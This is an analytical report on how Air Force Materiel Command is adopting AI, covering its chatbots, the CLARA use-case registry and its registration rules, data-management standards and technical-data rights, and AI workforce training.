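Most AFMC employees are more likely to use AI through a chatbot. In June 2024 the Department of the Air Force, working with the research laboratory, released NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot on the Pentagon's unclassified network. Users typed in a question or some text, got an answer or a draft, and decided what to do with it. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the department had tried models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The department also planned to add retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant internal documents and passes them to the model along with the question.

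The experiment was meant to show which model suits which task. Chandra Donelson, then the department's acting chief data and AI officer, said it was too early to commit to any model or vendor and the experiment would inform later policy and investment, according to Federal News Network. The Pentagon has since introduced GenAI.mil, so AFMC's staff no longer depend on a laboratory experiment for access to a chatbot.

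The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center reported that every seat was taken at an AI workshop at Tinker in July 2026 and latecomers stood along the walls. The turnout suggests that people are keen to learn, but it doesn't show whether AI saves them time.

Some offices have AI tools for their own kinds of document. In April 2026 AFMC announced one that helps flight-test engineers draft and compile information. The announcement's headline, "From weeks to minutes", presumably refers only to drafting, since an engineer still has to read the result. The KC-46 tanker office uses AI for part of its airworthiness evaluation, the check that an aircraft is safe to fly. Colonel David Hall said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026) that the AI goes through the documents and highlights anything abnormal for engineers to look into.

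### What the November plan could change

It is not clear how AFMC means to choose, fund and spread AI projects under the November plan, or which obstacles the plan names. Registering each use in CLARA should at least make it easier to see which projects exist. The command's experience so far gives a good idea of the harder decisions that come after that.

One question is how to choose among overlapping tools. In the summer of 2026, the F-16 office was experimenting with tools that predict which parts are most likely to ground the aircraft. The propulsion office was already using forecasting software on T-38 and C-130 engines and planned to extend it to the F100 engine. Officials in charge of training aircraft were interested in language models that find weak points in the parts supply. Brigadier General William Ottati, who is responsible for transport and tanker aircraft, said "it feels like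 there's a lot of tools out there".

AFMC may pay several times for similar tools when its offices experiment separately, though this makes sense while nobody knows what works, and an office that knows its aircraft may choose better than headquarters would. The Rapid Sustainment Office manages predictive maintenance projects whose teams want to join PANDA, which apparently leaves other projects free to stay outside. The department's April strategy was supposed to move the service away from isolated pilot projects, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Pushes ‘AI-First’ Strategy*. AFMC could help by requiring an office to show that existing tools do not meet its needs before it buys another.

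In December 2022 GAO made 16 recommendations to the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force, asking them to plan their use of predictive maintenance and assess how well it performs. The Pentagon generally agreed. Hegseth's memorandum has since made a tool's funding depend largely on how much people use it and what difference it makes. Low use was a problem for PANDA in 2023, and its effect is hard to prove while nobody can tell which removed parts really were about to fail. A chatbot would do well on use even if it saved little, because almost anyone can open it. If AFMC relied mainly on counts of users, it could favour chatbots over forecasts that save more money.

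Some kinds of AI are also easier to spread than others. The Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models is feasible for a chatbot because staff can keep working in the same way. A tool that forecasts failures depends on the records and sensors of a particular aircraft, so engineers have to adapt and check it for each type. AI-enabled maintenance is due to reach the B-52 bomber by the summer of 2027. Colonel Timothy Spaulding, who is in charge of bombers, said that getting reliable insights out of the B-52's decades of data is "super easy to say and very difficult to do in practice".

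The Minuteman III nuclear missile is likely to be even harder. The Air Force wants a single AI interface for maintaining it, but the information is spread across 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*. The missile may have to stay in service until it is 66 years old, or perhaps 80, so even a tool that takes several years to build could be useful for decades.

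## What is the CLARA registry, and what happens when a use case is entered in it?

The Department of the Air Force launched CLARA on 26 August 2024, more than two years before AFMC published its plan. Venice Goodwine, then the department's chief information officer, presented the registry at the department's annual technology conference. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force releases new tool to track development, spending on AI efforts* (2024), she wanted to use it to follow the progress of AI projects, track spending on them and find duplicate projects. She said Congress requires the department to have an AI inventory so that it can report its spending, though she did not name the law. She also hoped to learn how much time AI saves airmen and Space Force guardians.

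These aims need different information. To find duplicates, an analyst only needs a clear description of what each tool does. Costs are harder to determine, because someone has to decide how much of a contract counts as AI. C3 AI's contract for PANDA presumably counts in full, but a contract for overhauling engines might include an AI tool that the contractor never priced separately. Time saved is even harder to measure, because an office has to know how long the work took before it had the tool, and most offices probably don't track how long their paperwork takes.

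MeriTalk reporter Burgan noted that CLARA's users need a common access card, the chip card that military personnel, civilian employees and some contractors use to log in to Pentagon systems. The public can't look anything up in CLARA. The registry is in the department's AI Exchange App Store, next to AI tools for staff to try. Federal News Network reported that the department also has a website, AI Launch Point, where airmen and guardians can submit AI use cases. It is unclear whether these submissions end up in CLARA, or whether "submit" just means proposing an idea.

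The department does not appear to have published the number of entries in CLARA or a list of what each must contain. The LinkedIn post announcing the registry, quoted in CDO Magazine's *US Department of the Air Force Launches New Platform to Track AI* (2024), includes a promise to keep everyone "informed and aligned" but neither of these details. An entry presumably has at least a description, a responsible office and a stage of development, because tracking progress or spotting duplicates would be hard without them.

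### What AFMC's staff have to register

It is unclear which AI uses AFMC staff must register under the November plan, who must register them, or whether they must do so before the work starts.

Who registers a tool matters because several organisations can be involved with it. For example, a software company may build a tool that a program office at the Life Cycle Management Center buys and a depot uses. If the program office and the depot each expect the other to register it, nobody will, and if both register it, a reader may think there are two tools.

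Entering a use case early gives people elsewhere in the Air Force a chance to point out that they already have something similar, but the office knows much less about the tool at that stage and will have to correct the entry later. An entry made after the tool is in use will be more accurate, but the office will already have spent the money.

Chatbots make it unclear what counts as a use case. At the launch, Goodwine described how someone had evaluated a proposal with NIPRGPT and called this a "use case". If one in ten of AFMC's nearly 89,000 people found and registered one new task for a chatbot each month, CLARA would gain more than 100,000 entries a year from this command alone, too many for anyone to read. Civilian agencies avoid this problem by reporting consolidated information on certain widely used commercial AI, under the *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*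 (2026) from OMB, the White House budget office. AFMC could do the same for GenAI.mil, and ask for a separate entry only when an office builds a chatbot into a regular process, such as choosing between bids.

### The rules that already exist

The duty to register AI goes back to a memorandum, *Establishing Policy to Enable Compliance with Federal Artificial Intelligence Registration Guidance*, which the Department of the Air Force's chief information office issued on 6 November 2024. The memorandum is hard for outsiders to find. In January 2026, the department's public list of data and AI policies did not include it, although the list included several documents that only cardholders can open.

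Its effects are easier to see in Air Combat Command's Instruction 90-7010. The command divides the work of registration among several people:

- **Commanders and headquarters staff** must enforce the registration of all AI use cases and models in the department's official repositories.
- **The command's AI officer** makes sure that registration follows Pentagon guidance and happens on the department's own platforms.
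- **AI stewards**, who look after AI systems within a unit, make sure that models are in the repository and that the entries contain what the Pentagon demands. They also have to identify each model's owner and a plan for keeping the model working.

The department's registry leaves out models that support intelligence work, because an entry could reveal operations or classified information. Those models go into a repository of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence instead. AFMC may well have similar gaps, given its work on nuclear weapons and secret research.

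Air Combat Command set no deadline for registering a new use, and registration is one of the seven requirements without a waiver tier. The command does not name CLARA in its registration rules. It refers to the official "repositories" for use cases and models, which suggests that use cases and models are registered in different places and that CLARA is one of them.

Keeping both kinds of record is sensible because one model can have several uses. Suppose the engine depot at Tinker has a model that finds cracks in photographs of turbine blades. Inspectors use it on two types of engine, and a supply office uses its crack counts to estimate how many new blades to order, so the model has three uses. If a new coating on the blades causes the model to miss cracks, engineers need to warn everyone who relies on it. They can do that quickly if the model's record links to all three uses. A list of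 uses alone would help only if every entry used the same name for the model.

Other commands may not give registration the same priority. None of the 28 objectives that Air Education and Training Command set in August 2026 is about registering AI uses, though its people presumably still have to follow the department's memorandum. One of the command's measures of success is an increase in the number of AI projects that units have built and deployed, and it will need some sort of list to count them.

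### Registration and approval

No Air Combat Command rule makes registration a form of approval. The command tells its units to enforce "registration and processing compliance" but does not define "processing", which could mean that somebody examines each entry. The command's AI officer also has duties to advise on investments and arrange waivers, but these are separate from registration.

Federal rules for AI also tend to separate tracking a use from reviewing it. A government document published by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, lists two separate duties for agencies: tracking "high-impact" uses centrally, and setting up an independent review of them before anyone accepts the risk. Software also commonly needs an authority to operate, which is a security permit for running it on a military network. A CLARA entry would not replace that permit. Air Education and Training Command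 wants to cut the average time to get one by 40%.

AFMC could still make registration a condition for something else, such as funding, by refusing to pay for an AI tool without a CLARA number. This would make the registry more complete, since offices would have to register their tools to get money. It would add little delay if the number were issued automatically. If an official had to approve each entry first, CLARA would become a permit system, and offices in a hurry would be tempted to describe their AI as ordinary software. A slow permit would also conflict with Hegseth's orders to speed up adoption. An automatic number looks like the better choice for most tools, with a separate approval for risky ones.

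Whatever AFMC decides, an entry should show clearly whether anyone has approved the tool. CLARA is in the same app store as tools that the department has released for staff to try, so a mechanic who finds a crack detector in CLARA could easily assume that someone has checked that it works.

### A crack detector from idea to retirement

The crack detector at Tinker also illustrates what registration might involve over the life of a tool. The table uses Air Combat Command's instruction, which does not bind the depot, as a stand-in and marks the steps that are assumed.

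| Stage | What happens at the depot | Basis for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | An engineer searches CLARA for similar tools and checks whether the depot has enough good photographs | Air Combat Command includes the data check in the work of its stewards. The search is assumed. |
| Trial | The depot tries a company's product on old photographs and makes no entry | Air Combat Command exempts tests of products that it is considering from its instruction. |
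| Entry | The depot starts using the product. A steward registers the use and the model, and identifies an owner and a plan for upkeep | Air Combat Command requires all of this, but gives no date. |
| Review | Someone at headquarters reads the entry and asks whether another depot already has such a tool | Assumed. Air Combat Command's AI officer must help to eliminate duplicate work, but has no stated duty to read each entry. |
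| Update | The company retrains the model, and the steward corrects the entry | The correction is assumed. Air Combat Command does require its AI officer to keep evaluating AI systems in use. |
| Retirement | The depot moves to a better product, and the steward closes the old entry without deleting it | Air Combat Command makes commanders manage moves from old systems to approved ones. Closing the entry is assumed. |

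The exemption for trials spares people paperwork on products they may reject within a week, but it also allows two depots to test the same product at the same time without either trial appearing in the registry. A short entry for any trial longer than, say, two months would prevent most of this duplication.

The entry would also have to record whether the tool is high-impact. Air Combat Command uses OMB's definition, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on, among other things, health and safety. If the crack detector only sorts the photographs so that inspectors see the worst blades first, and they still look at every blade, it is probably not high-impact. But if inspectors look only at the blades the model flags, the model's output determines which blades go back into an engine without anyone looking at them, and a missed crack could destroy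 the engine.

A busy depot could gradually shift from the first way of working to the second without any change to the software. The original entry would then be wrong about how inspectors use the tool, which matters most, and a process that required updates only after a new software version would not detect the change. The steward would have to periodically ask the inspectors how they actually use the tool, and could do so during a yearly self-assessment like Air Combat Command's.

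### Civilian inventories and the military exemption

Civilian agencies work under stricter disclosure rules. The Advancing American AI Act, a 2020 executive order and a 2025 OMB memorandum require them, with limited exceptions, to inventory their AI uses every year. Agencies publish these inventories. They must also report any waivers from OMB's rules for high-impact AI.

In the *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024), the Department of Defense's Chief Digital and AI Office said that the act exempts the department from reporting an inventory. The office said it was still identifying uses that might affect people's rights or safety, and making sure that each one followed OMB's risk rules at the time. The military also keeps lists of its own. Air Combat Command, for example, calls for a detailed inventory of its high-risk and high-impact AI, including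 the risks, the context of use and the rules that apply.

This makes the title of the November 2024 memorandum a little odd, since it refers to complying with "federal" guidance on registration. Perhaps the department meant Pentagon guidance, or the demand from Congress that Goodwine had mentioned at CLARA's launch.

There is good reason to keep some entries secret, because an adversary could use a full list of the Air Force's AI to choose which systems to attack and which data to corrupt. The case for secrecy is much weaker for office work. If the proposal in Goodwine's example was a company's bid, the company would have a fair interest in knowing that a chatbot had helped to judge it. But it could not learn this from CLARA unless one of its employees had a card and the right access. AFMC signs so many contracts that the question is likely to come up again. The command could publish a short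 list of its unclassified office uses without revealing much of military value.

### How reliable is a list like this?

CLARA could have errors like those found in civilian agencies' AI inventories. In December 2023, GAO reported that 20 of the 23 civilian agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Five of the 20 had given complete information on every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as entries missing the stage of development, and two inventories included uses that were not AI. Agencies have had practice since then, so their inventories may be more accurate in 2026. But CLARA has fewer outside readers to notice mistakes, and AFMC's work is more varied than that of most civilian agencies.

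Missing entries do more damage to the search for duplicates than one might expect. Suppose that two depots have each bought a crack detector, and that any given tool has an 80% chance of being in CLARA. An analyst at headquarters can spot the duplicate only if both tools are there, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If only half of all tools are in the registry, it falls to 25%. (This assumes that one depot's decision to register has no influence on the other's.)

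An engineer who searches CLARA before buying needs to find only the other depot's entry, so the chances are 80% and 50%. The search also happens before the money is spent. AFMC would therefore probably gain more from requiring buyers to search the registry first than from asking headquarters to review it once a year.

Vague entries lower these chances further. An engineer who searches for "turbine blade" will not find a tool that another depot described as "computer vision for quality assurance". A short list of standard categories would help, as would a field for the part or aircraft the tool deals with. The engineer could also use a language model to search by meaning rather than exact words, which would find some badly worded entries, but not one that says only "AI pilot project".

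Entries also go out of date, and chatbots will make this worse. If the Pentagon meets its 30-day target for new models, an entry that names the model behind an office tool could be wrong several times a year, unless the system updates that field automatically. The name of the person responsible can also go out of date, because people in the Air Force change jobs every few years. A registry is most useful when something has gone wrong and somebody has to be called at once, so it is safer to list an office and its shared telephone number than a person who may have changed jobs.

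The people who fill in CLARA get little in return, at least at first. An engineer spends half an hour on an entry that benefits someone at another base, and may get questions from headquarters as a result. But an office with a successful tool has a reason to make it visible, since funding now depends largely on use and results. Offices with failed projects have no such reason, although a record of what did not work might save others the most money.

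Registration could become a target of the campaign against bureaucracy. The Department of the Air Force's April strategy promises to keep "enterprise-wide visibility" of all AI development, but also to challenge old requirements that are not in any statute and add no direct value for the people who fight. The Advancing American AI Act does not require the Pentagon to report an inventory, so an office that finds CLARA burdensome might ask the Barrier Removal Board for a waiver. Whether the board could grant one would depend on the law that Goodwine did not name.

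## How are the command's data to be managed?

The November plan covers data management, but its rules on ownership, cataloguing, quality, sharing, platforms and deadlines remain unclear. The Data Strategy that the Department of the Air Force (2026) published in April explains how the department wants all its organisations to handle data into 2031. AFMC has to work within that strategy, and so do companies whose contracts require them to follow the department's rules.

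The department admitted that poor labelling and cataloguing have made most of its data impossible to find or use, and that it can't measure how ready its data is. It also complained that the appeal of quick charts competes with the quality of the underlying data.

The strategy's data objectives are to share data faster, make it more reliable and use it in more decisions. None has a numerical target or a deadline, although the department promised "clear milestones". One aim is to raise the percentage of data assets with "documented quality metrics". A depot could do this without improving its records, by documenting that they are bad, but that would still help analysts know which records not to rely on.

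### Seven tests for one turbine blade

The department judges data by the Pentagon's seven tests, known as VAULTIS. The table applies them to a hypothetical record of a cracked turbine blade in the engine shop at Tinker.

| Test | A record that fails | A record that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | The record is in a file on a shop computer, and no catalogue lists it | A catalogue entry tells analysts that the shop has blade inspections going back to 2015 |
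| Accessible | An engineer at another base emails the shop and waits for a copy | The engineer logs in and gets the record, because her job entitles her to it |
| Understandable | "Bld crk 3" | "Crack, 3 mm, leading edge", with a data dictionary that defines each field |
| Linked | "Blade 14", meaning its position in the engine | Serial numbers for the blade and the engine, which also appear in flight and supply records |
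| Trustworthy | Somebody changed the length from 8 to 3, and nobody can tell who or why | The record shows who measured the crack, with which instrument, and every later correction |
| Interoperable | A scan of a paper form | Standard fields and units that other systems can read without retyping |
| Secure | Anyone on the shop's network can open and overwrite the file | Only authorised people can read the record, and fewer can change it |

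The trustworthy test is the most detailed. The department wants to track the provenance of data (where it came from), its lineage (which systems it passed through and what they changed) and its pedigree (how good the origin and the route were). For the blade, provenance would be a particular gauge at Tinker, and lineage would include a conversion from inches to millimetres. If the gauge later turns out to be faulty, analysts can find every measurement that came from it.

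A record can pass all seven tests and still be wrong, for instance because the inspector misread the gauge. Tracking makes such mistakes easier to trace but doesn't prevent them.

Many records may fail at least one test, even if the score on each test looks good. If 90% of records pass each test and the failures are unrelated, only about 48% pass all seven (0.9⁷). The real share would probably be higher, because records in a neglected spreadsheet tend to fail several tests at once. But if AFMC reported only a separate score for each test, its data could look much readier than they are.

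### How the data mesh would work

To meet this standard, the department chose a data mesh, which gives responsibility to "data domains". A Domain Principal, who is a general or a senior civilian, leads each domain and must make sure that its data sources get enough resources and comply with policy. The department's data and AI office supplies a thin layer of shared technology to connect the domains.

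Suppose an analyst at Wright-Patterson wants every inspection of a certain type of blade. The engine shop's system has already sent a description of its records to the domain's catalogue, and the department's catalogue collects these descriptions from every domain. The records stay at Tinker. She searches by meaning, so she finds the inspections even if the shop calls its blades "airfoils". The system checks who she is and what her role allows her to see. Her software then requests the records through an API, a standard interface for getting data from another program. A gateway monitors these requests and limits how many can arrive at once. AI models can get data the same way, and the department explicitly counts them as users of its data.

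The analyst should receive a "data product", meaning data that somebody has designed for its users and keeps improving. For blades, this could be one history per serial number, with flight hours, inspections and repairs in consistent units and a note of known gaps. If analysts received only the raw inspection table, each would have to compile that history again.

The department did not require a named owner for each product. The Domain Principal comes closest, but a general is unlikely to answer an analyst's questions about a blank column. A data steward would be better suited to this work. The Data Strategy does not define that role, though its references include an April 2021 Department of the Air Force instruction on data sharing and stewardship. In the engine shop, a steward would probably keep the definitions up to date, track down missing serial numbers and handle unusual requests for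 access.

The principal for blade records is also uncertain. The Department of the Air Force describes a domain in one place as an organisational unit and in another as a collection of data about a mission area. If domains are organisational units, each of AFMC's centres could run its own. If they are based on mission areas, depot and flying squadron records might belong to one maintenance domain, possibly under a general outside AFMC. A single domain would be better for forecasting failures, because a blade's history begins in a squadron and continues in a depot. But it would give AFMC less control over its own records.

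The Department of the Air Force had attempted a shared catalogue before the mesh. An earlier memorandum in its list of policies set a precedent for listing data in an enterprise catalogue on a platform called VAULT, and ended the requirement for support agreements when the department's organisations exchange data. Yet in April 2026 the department still listed the lack of a self-service catalogue as a problem. Perhaps the old catalogue was too hard to use, or too few offices had filled it in.

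Automatic labelling would help with the second problem, and the department wants it for every data source. Elsewhere in the Air Force, Colonel John Ohlund, who leads a team working on the Advanced Battle Management System, sees business opportunities for companies that can use AI to tag its data, according to Host's *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors for AI* (2026). Battle data differs a lot from engine records, so AFMC would have to test any such tool on its own files.

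### Old systems, secrets and shorthand

AFMC maintains equipment for decades, so it also has decades of software. TechRadar described the Minuteman III missile's maintenance data as spread across 60 disconnected systems. Linking every pair directly would take 1,770 connections (60 × 59 ÷ 2), while giving each system one standard interface would take 60 interfaces. Engineers would never build all 1,770 links, because few of these systems need data from all the others. Still, the Department of the Air Force blames connecting systems one pair at a time for delays, duplicate data and security problems.

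Some old systems can't support an API. The department wants their owners to upgrade them or find another reasonable, standardised way to share the data. A nightly export might be enough for someone ordering blades a year ahead, but it would be much less useful to a mechanic deciding whether an aircraft can take off in an hour.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because good engineering alone can't solve it. The department's rules cover data from unclassified up to top secret, as well as special access programs, which further restrict who may know about them. The new catalogue is supposed to span all these levels while showing people only what they need to know. Even a catalogue entry can reveal, for example, that a secret coating for turbine blades exists.

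Combining unclassified records can also reveal secret information. One repair record reveals little, but thousands together could show how many bombers are fit to fly this week. An analyst who pools records to train a model may therefore create a dataset that needs more protection than any of its sources, and she may have to move the work to a network where fewer colleagues can help. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) reported that the department is prioritizing automated multi-level security so that people in combat keep access to critical information. Such software could help AFMC too, but somebody still has to decide what a combination of records reveals.

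The Department of the Air Force lists errors in data entry among its problems, especially in personnel records. Maintenance records probably contain them too, because mechanics often fill in the records at the end of a job, when the next one is waiting. For the same fault, one mechanic may write "cracked", another "crk", and a third only "replaced blade". If 1,000 blades cracked last year and 300 of the entries don't contain the word "crack", a program that searches for that word will count 700. A supply office that relies on that count may order 300 blades too few.

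A language model could sort most of these entries and transcribe handwritten ones from scans. It would sometimes guess wrong, particularly with entries like "replaced blade", which don't give a reason. AFMC should therefore keep the original wording and mark which labels came from a model, so that later analysts don't mistake a model's guess for something a mechanic saw. Drop-down menus would prevent some confusion in new records, but a mechanic in a hurry may pick "other" every time.

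The Pentagon's inspector general listed flawed data as one of the obstacles to predictive maintenance, and better algorithms won't make up for a missing reason or serial number.

### Who controls the manufacturer's data?

AFMC also needs data that it doesn't fully control. People often say that manufacturers "own" the technical data for military equipment, and usually they do. The government gets a licence, and under US procurement rules its breadth depends mainly on who paid for the development:

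- **The government paid for all of it.** The government normally gets unlimited rights and can hand the drawings to anyone, including a competitor of the company that made them.
- **The company paid for all of it.** The government normally gets limited rights. It can use the drawings internally, but generally can't let another company manufacture parts from them.
- **Both paid.** The government can usually share the drawings with other contractors for government work, but not for commercial use.

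Maintenance is an important exception. The government generally gets unlimited rights to the data it needs to operate and maintain equipment, even if the company paid for the development. But the exception doesn't cover detailed manufacturing and process data, and the government and the company can easily disagree about where maintenance ends and manufacturing begins. For example, instructions for restoring a blade's coating may reveal how the company makes the coating.

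A right to data is also of little use unless the company delivers the data, so the contract has to list the drawings, fault codes or software files that the company must hand over, and their format. The C-130J's mechanics had to work by trial and error because the Air Force had not bought the aircraft's detailed data.

Companies have a serious argument for keeping control of their technical data. A manufacturer may have spent years and a lot of its own money developing an engine blade that survives more heat, and a rival with the drawings could sell copies without having paid for the development. If the Air Force insisted on full rights to all the data, some companies would charge much more, and others might keep their best technology out of military products. But an engine can stay in service for decades, and a depot without the drawings may depend on one supplier for all that time, whatever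 its prices and delivery times.

Whether the drawings are worth buying depends largely on how long the engine will fly. If the only manufacturer charges $10,000 for a blade and competitors would charge $7,000, competition would save the Air Force $6 million a year on purchases of 2,000 blades. If the rights cost $50 million, they would pay for themselves in a little over eight years, leaving aside the cost of testing a new supplier's blades. Buying them would make sense for an engine with 30 years of service left, but not for one that will retire in five.

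The best time to negotiate over data is while companies are still competing for the contract. But the program office then has to spend money early for savings that will mostly benefit its successors. The Department of the Air Force also concedes that its people know too little about data standards throughout the buying process, starting when they write requirements. AFMC does much of this buying, so it could probably improve its future data more through contracts than by cleaning up old files.

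For AI, drawings may matter less than the readings from an aircraft's sensors. Even when the Air Force has these readings, they can be in a format that only the manufacturer's software can decode. AFMC could ask for the readings in an open format, an explanation of every fault code, and permission to train models on both, which would be enough for a forecasting model. A company should find this easier to accept than granting full rights to the design, though one that sells its own forecasting service may object to helping a competitor.

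### Keep the data at the depot or put it in one place?

The department argues for leaving data with the units that produce it, partly because, in its experience, people who depend on central platforms often get incomplete feeds set up for one purpose. A feed for budgeting, for example, might include the hours that mechanics spent on an engine blade but not the length of the crack. The engine shop also knows things that never reach a database, such as that one gauge always read slightly short. If the shop is responsible for the data, it can correct the measurements before anyone uses them in a forecast.

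The first argument for one central store is a shortage of data specialists. The Department of the Air Force says that it has few experts in data architecture and engineering, and that commanders lack the staff and money to make data a priority. But the mesh requires every domain to run a catalogue, monitor quality and maintain interfaces. The Sustainment Center is perhaps large enough to find specialists for this work. A small office that looks after one old aircraft may not have any, and its data could stay as bad as it is now.

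Training AI models is another reason to bring data together. Training may require reading millions of records many times, and a gateway that limits requests would slow this down, so it is usually quicker to copy everything to one place first. Air Education and Training Command leans towards centralisation in its own modernisation, and expects its leaders to "enforce enterprise consolidation".

But a central store also has risks. An intruder could take far more from it than from a single depot, and its users depend on whichever office runs it. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, for example, reported directly to the deputy secretary until 2025, when the Pentagon put it under the under secretary for research and engineering. AFMC had no say in this change. Some analysts feared that it would sideline the office's work, while Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, said in Federal News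 Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it allowed the office "to move much more quickly".

The two approaches are easier to combine than they appear, and the mesh already has a centrally funded catalogue. AFMC could leave the authoritative record with the depot and let engineers make copies for training models, as long as each copy carries a date and a link to its source. Anyone who finds an error would report it to the depot instead of fixing only the copy. Without such a rule, AFMC could end up with several conflicting versions of the same record.

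Units that keep their own data can refuse to share it. Hegseth's seven-day limit for justifying a refusal covers only requests from the Chief Digital and AI Office, and the Data Strategy has no similar deadline for requests between AFMC centres. AFMC could set one, since otherwise a centre can refuse by not answering.

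## How will the workforce be trained?

It is unclear whom AFMC intends to train under the November 2026 strategy, what the training will cover, when it will be completed, what standard staff will have to meet, or whether they can decline it.

Requiring even a short course for everyone would be a large commitment. Four hours each for nearly 89,000 people comes to about 356,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 200 people. An employee who saved five minutes a week from the training would recover the four hours within a year. Many office workers could probably save that much time with a chatbot, but a mechanic who works on engines all day might not. A course on reading forecasts may help mechanics more than one on writing prompts.

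### The department's plan for AI talent

AFMC's training has to fit the AI Hiring and Talent Development Plan, which the Department of the Air Force approved in April 2026. The plan aims to recruit and retain AI specialists and to train the whole workforce. Hegseth's deadline for such plans was 10 March, so the department apparently missed it by several weeks, unless it had already sent the Pentagon a draft.

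The department wants to hire faster for essential AI jobs, offer financial incentives and match candidates with important projects, according to AFLCMC. Matching people with projects could help AFMC, which has work that few companies can offer, such as steering satellites. But much of its AI work is more routine, like matching the serial numbers of fuel pumps, and recruits who joined to work on satellites may not stay long if they are given that work instead.

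The main proposal for retaining people is a "Dual-Track Career Model", which lets engineers win promotion as technical experts. In most large organisations, engineers eventually have to supervise others to be promoted, so a good programmer may end up doing administrative work. The department also wants to include members of the Air National Guard and the Reserve who work with AI in their civilian jobs. This gets around the pay problem, since a company pays most of their salary.

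MilitarySpot's *Air Force Develops ‘Civilians We Need’ Career Model* (2022) had already described a dual-track model for the department's civilians, with separate paths for leaders and technical experts. The federal government also has senior posts for scientists and other specialists who don't run large organisations. The Department of the Air Force (2025) called in its workforce objectives for identifying positions and programs that prepare employees for these posts. Because the senior posts already exist, the new model will make a difference mainly if the department creates enough mid-level technical posts.

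People in uniform also have some technical career paths. The Air Force announced in February 2024 that it would bring back warrant officers, who rank between enlisted members and commissioned officers and usually specialise in a technical field. *Should U.S. Air Force Warrant Officers Attend Professional Military Education?* (Atkinson and Clague, 2025) gives communications and cyber operations as examples of the skills that the Air Force wants warrant officers to preserve. For commissioned officers, *Specialist or Technical Career Track Officers* (Clague, 2025) examines how the Army and Navy select, train and promote specialists. It concludes that the department could let officers transfer into technical tracks, require special training, and promote them through the same structure as other officers. The shared promotion structure could be a weakness if promotion boards continue to favour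 people who have commanded units.

### From finishing a course to proving a skill

The April plan's third aim is training, starting with basic AI literacy for all personnel. David Wolfe, the Air Force's most senior enlisted member, said on 8 May that the service was preparing to roll out this training, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF* noted no clear start date. Wolfe compared the arrival of AI to that of desktop computers and email. For example, he said AI could organise records to make them easier for promotion boards to judge, while people would still choose whom to promote.

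The department plans to require people who hold or want AI jobs to prove their skills. Previously they only had to complete a course, according to Military Times' *Air Force releases plan to recruit, retain AI professionals* (2026). The change apparently doesn't apply to everyone else, so a mechanic or an accountant might still pass the baseline training just by finishing it.

The skills needed go well beyond programming. In its April strategy, the Department of the Air Force called it a "common misperception" that AI belongs with information technology, and said that AI staff also need statistical reasoning, process mapping, communication skills and a good understanding of the work itself. This suits AFMC, because someone who has spent years in the engine shop knows, unlike a newly hired programmer, why a mechanic might write only "replaced blade".

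The table gives some invented examples of how a test of skill could differ from a quiz at the end of a course.

| Job | Quiz question | Task that demonstrates the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting officer | What does "any lawful use" mean? | Find what is missing from a draft contract for a forecasting tool, such as the right to train models on sensor readings |
| Maintenance planner | What is a false alarm? | Decide which of 67 alerts to act on this week, and explain why |
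| Data steward | What does VAULTIS stand for? | Rewrite 50 real repair entries so that an analyst at another base can use them |
| Office worker | Can a chatbot make mistakes? | Find the invented figure in a chatbot's summary of a report |

Tasks like these take longer to mark than a quiz, and the examiner has to understand both AI and the job. AFMC may have few such people, and they are probably busy building or buying AI tools. Candidates could also get a chatbot to do the task. That would be acceptable if they will use one on the job anyway, but the examiner should then choose problems the chatbot tends to get wrong, since employees have to be able to notice its mistakes.

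Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reported that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. If a chatbot misreads a parts list, an employee can throw away the bad draft, but an agent with permission to place orders could buy the wrong parts before anyone checks its work. Its user therefore has to know what to let it do and how to stop it.

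The department has tried to raise digital literacy across its workforce before. In 2021 it added digital literacy to 23 other competencies that it wants all its personnel to have, according to Flack in *Data Literacy for All*. That was evidently not enough, because a study by the research institute RAND a few years later still found a critical gap in digital fluency among active-duty airmen, Obis reported in *Air Force lacks critical skills in digital fluency, data analysis*. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had commissioned the study after announcing a reorganisation in February 2024.

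### What AFMC has taught so far

AFMC staff had access to AI courses well before the November plan. In February 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office sponsored a three-day course on AI for acquisition at the University of Dayton Research Institute, near AFMC's headquarters. Participants learned how to identify, buy and use AI, discussed ethics and governance, tried out tools and practised preparing data for them. In *AFMC’s digital transformation efforts aim to unleash the potential of AI innovation*, Dietrick quoted one participant, Matteo Palazzo of the KC-46 tanker office, who called the training "transformative". Dietrick gave no attendance figure and did not mention a test. Praise during a course is weak evidence, and it would be more useful to know whether Palazzo's office wrote a better contract a year later.

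The Air Force Research Laboratory has instead made guides for particular jobs. Each guide has sample prompts and examples of tasks a chatbot can help with. According to Hawkins's *Tailoring Generative AI*, the laboratory had guides for supervisors, administrative staff and human resources by late March 2025, and those for acquisition, legal and public affairs staff were due soon. The laboratory was also starting hands-on workshops. Hawkins used the department's own experimental chatbot to help write the article.

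Job-specific guides make sense because new users seldom know what to ask a chatbot. A general course might explain what a language model is, while a guide for human resources can show how to turn rough notes into a job description. The guides need updating because a prompt that works well with one model may be unnecessary with the next, and staff have since gained access to the commercial models on GenAI.mil.

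Acquisition staff were not in the first group to get a guide, although they are arguably the people AFMC most needs to train. Their mistakes can last much longer than a supervisor's poor use of a chatbot, which might lose someone an afternoon's work. If a contracting officer forgets to ask for an aircraft's fault data, mechanics can be without it for decades.

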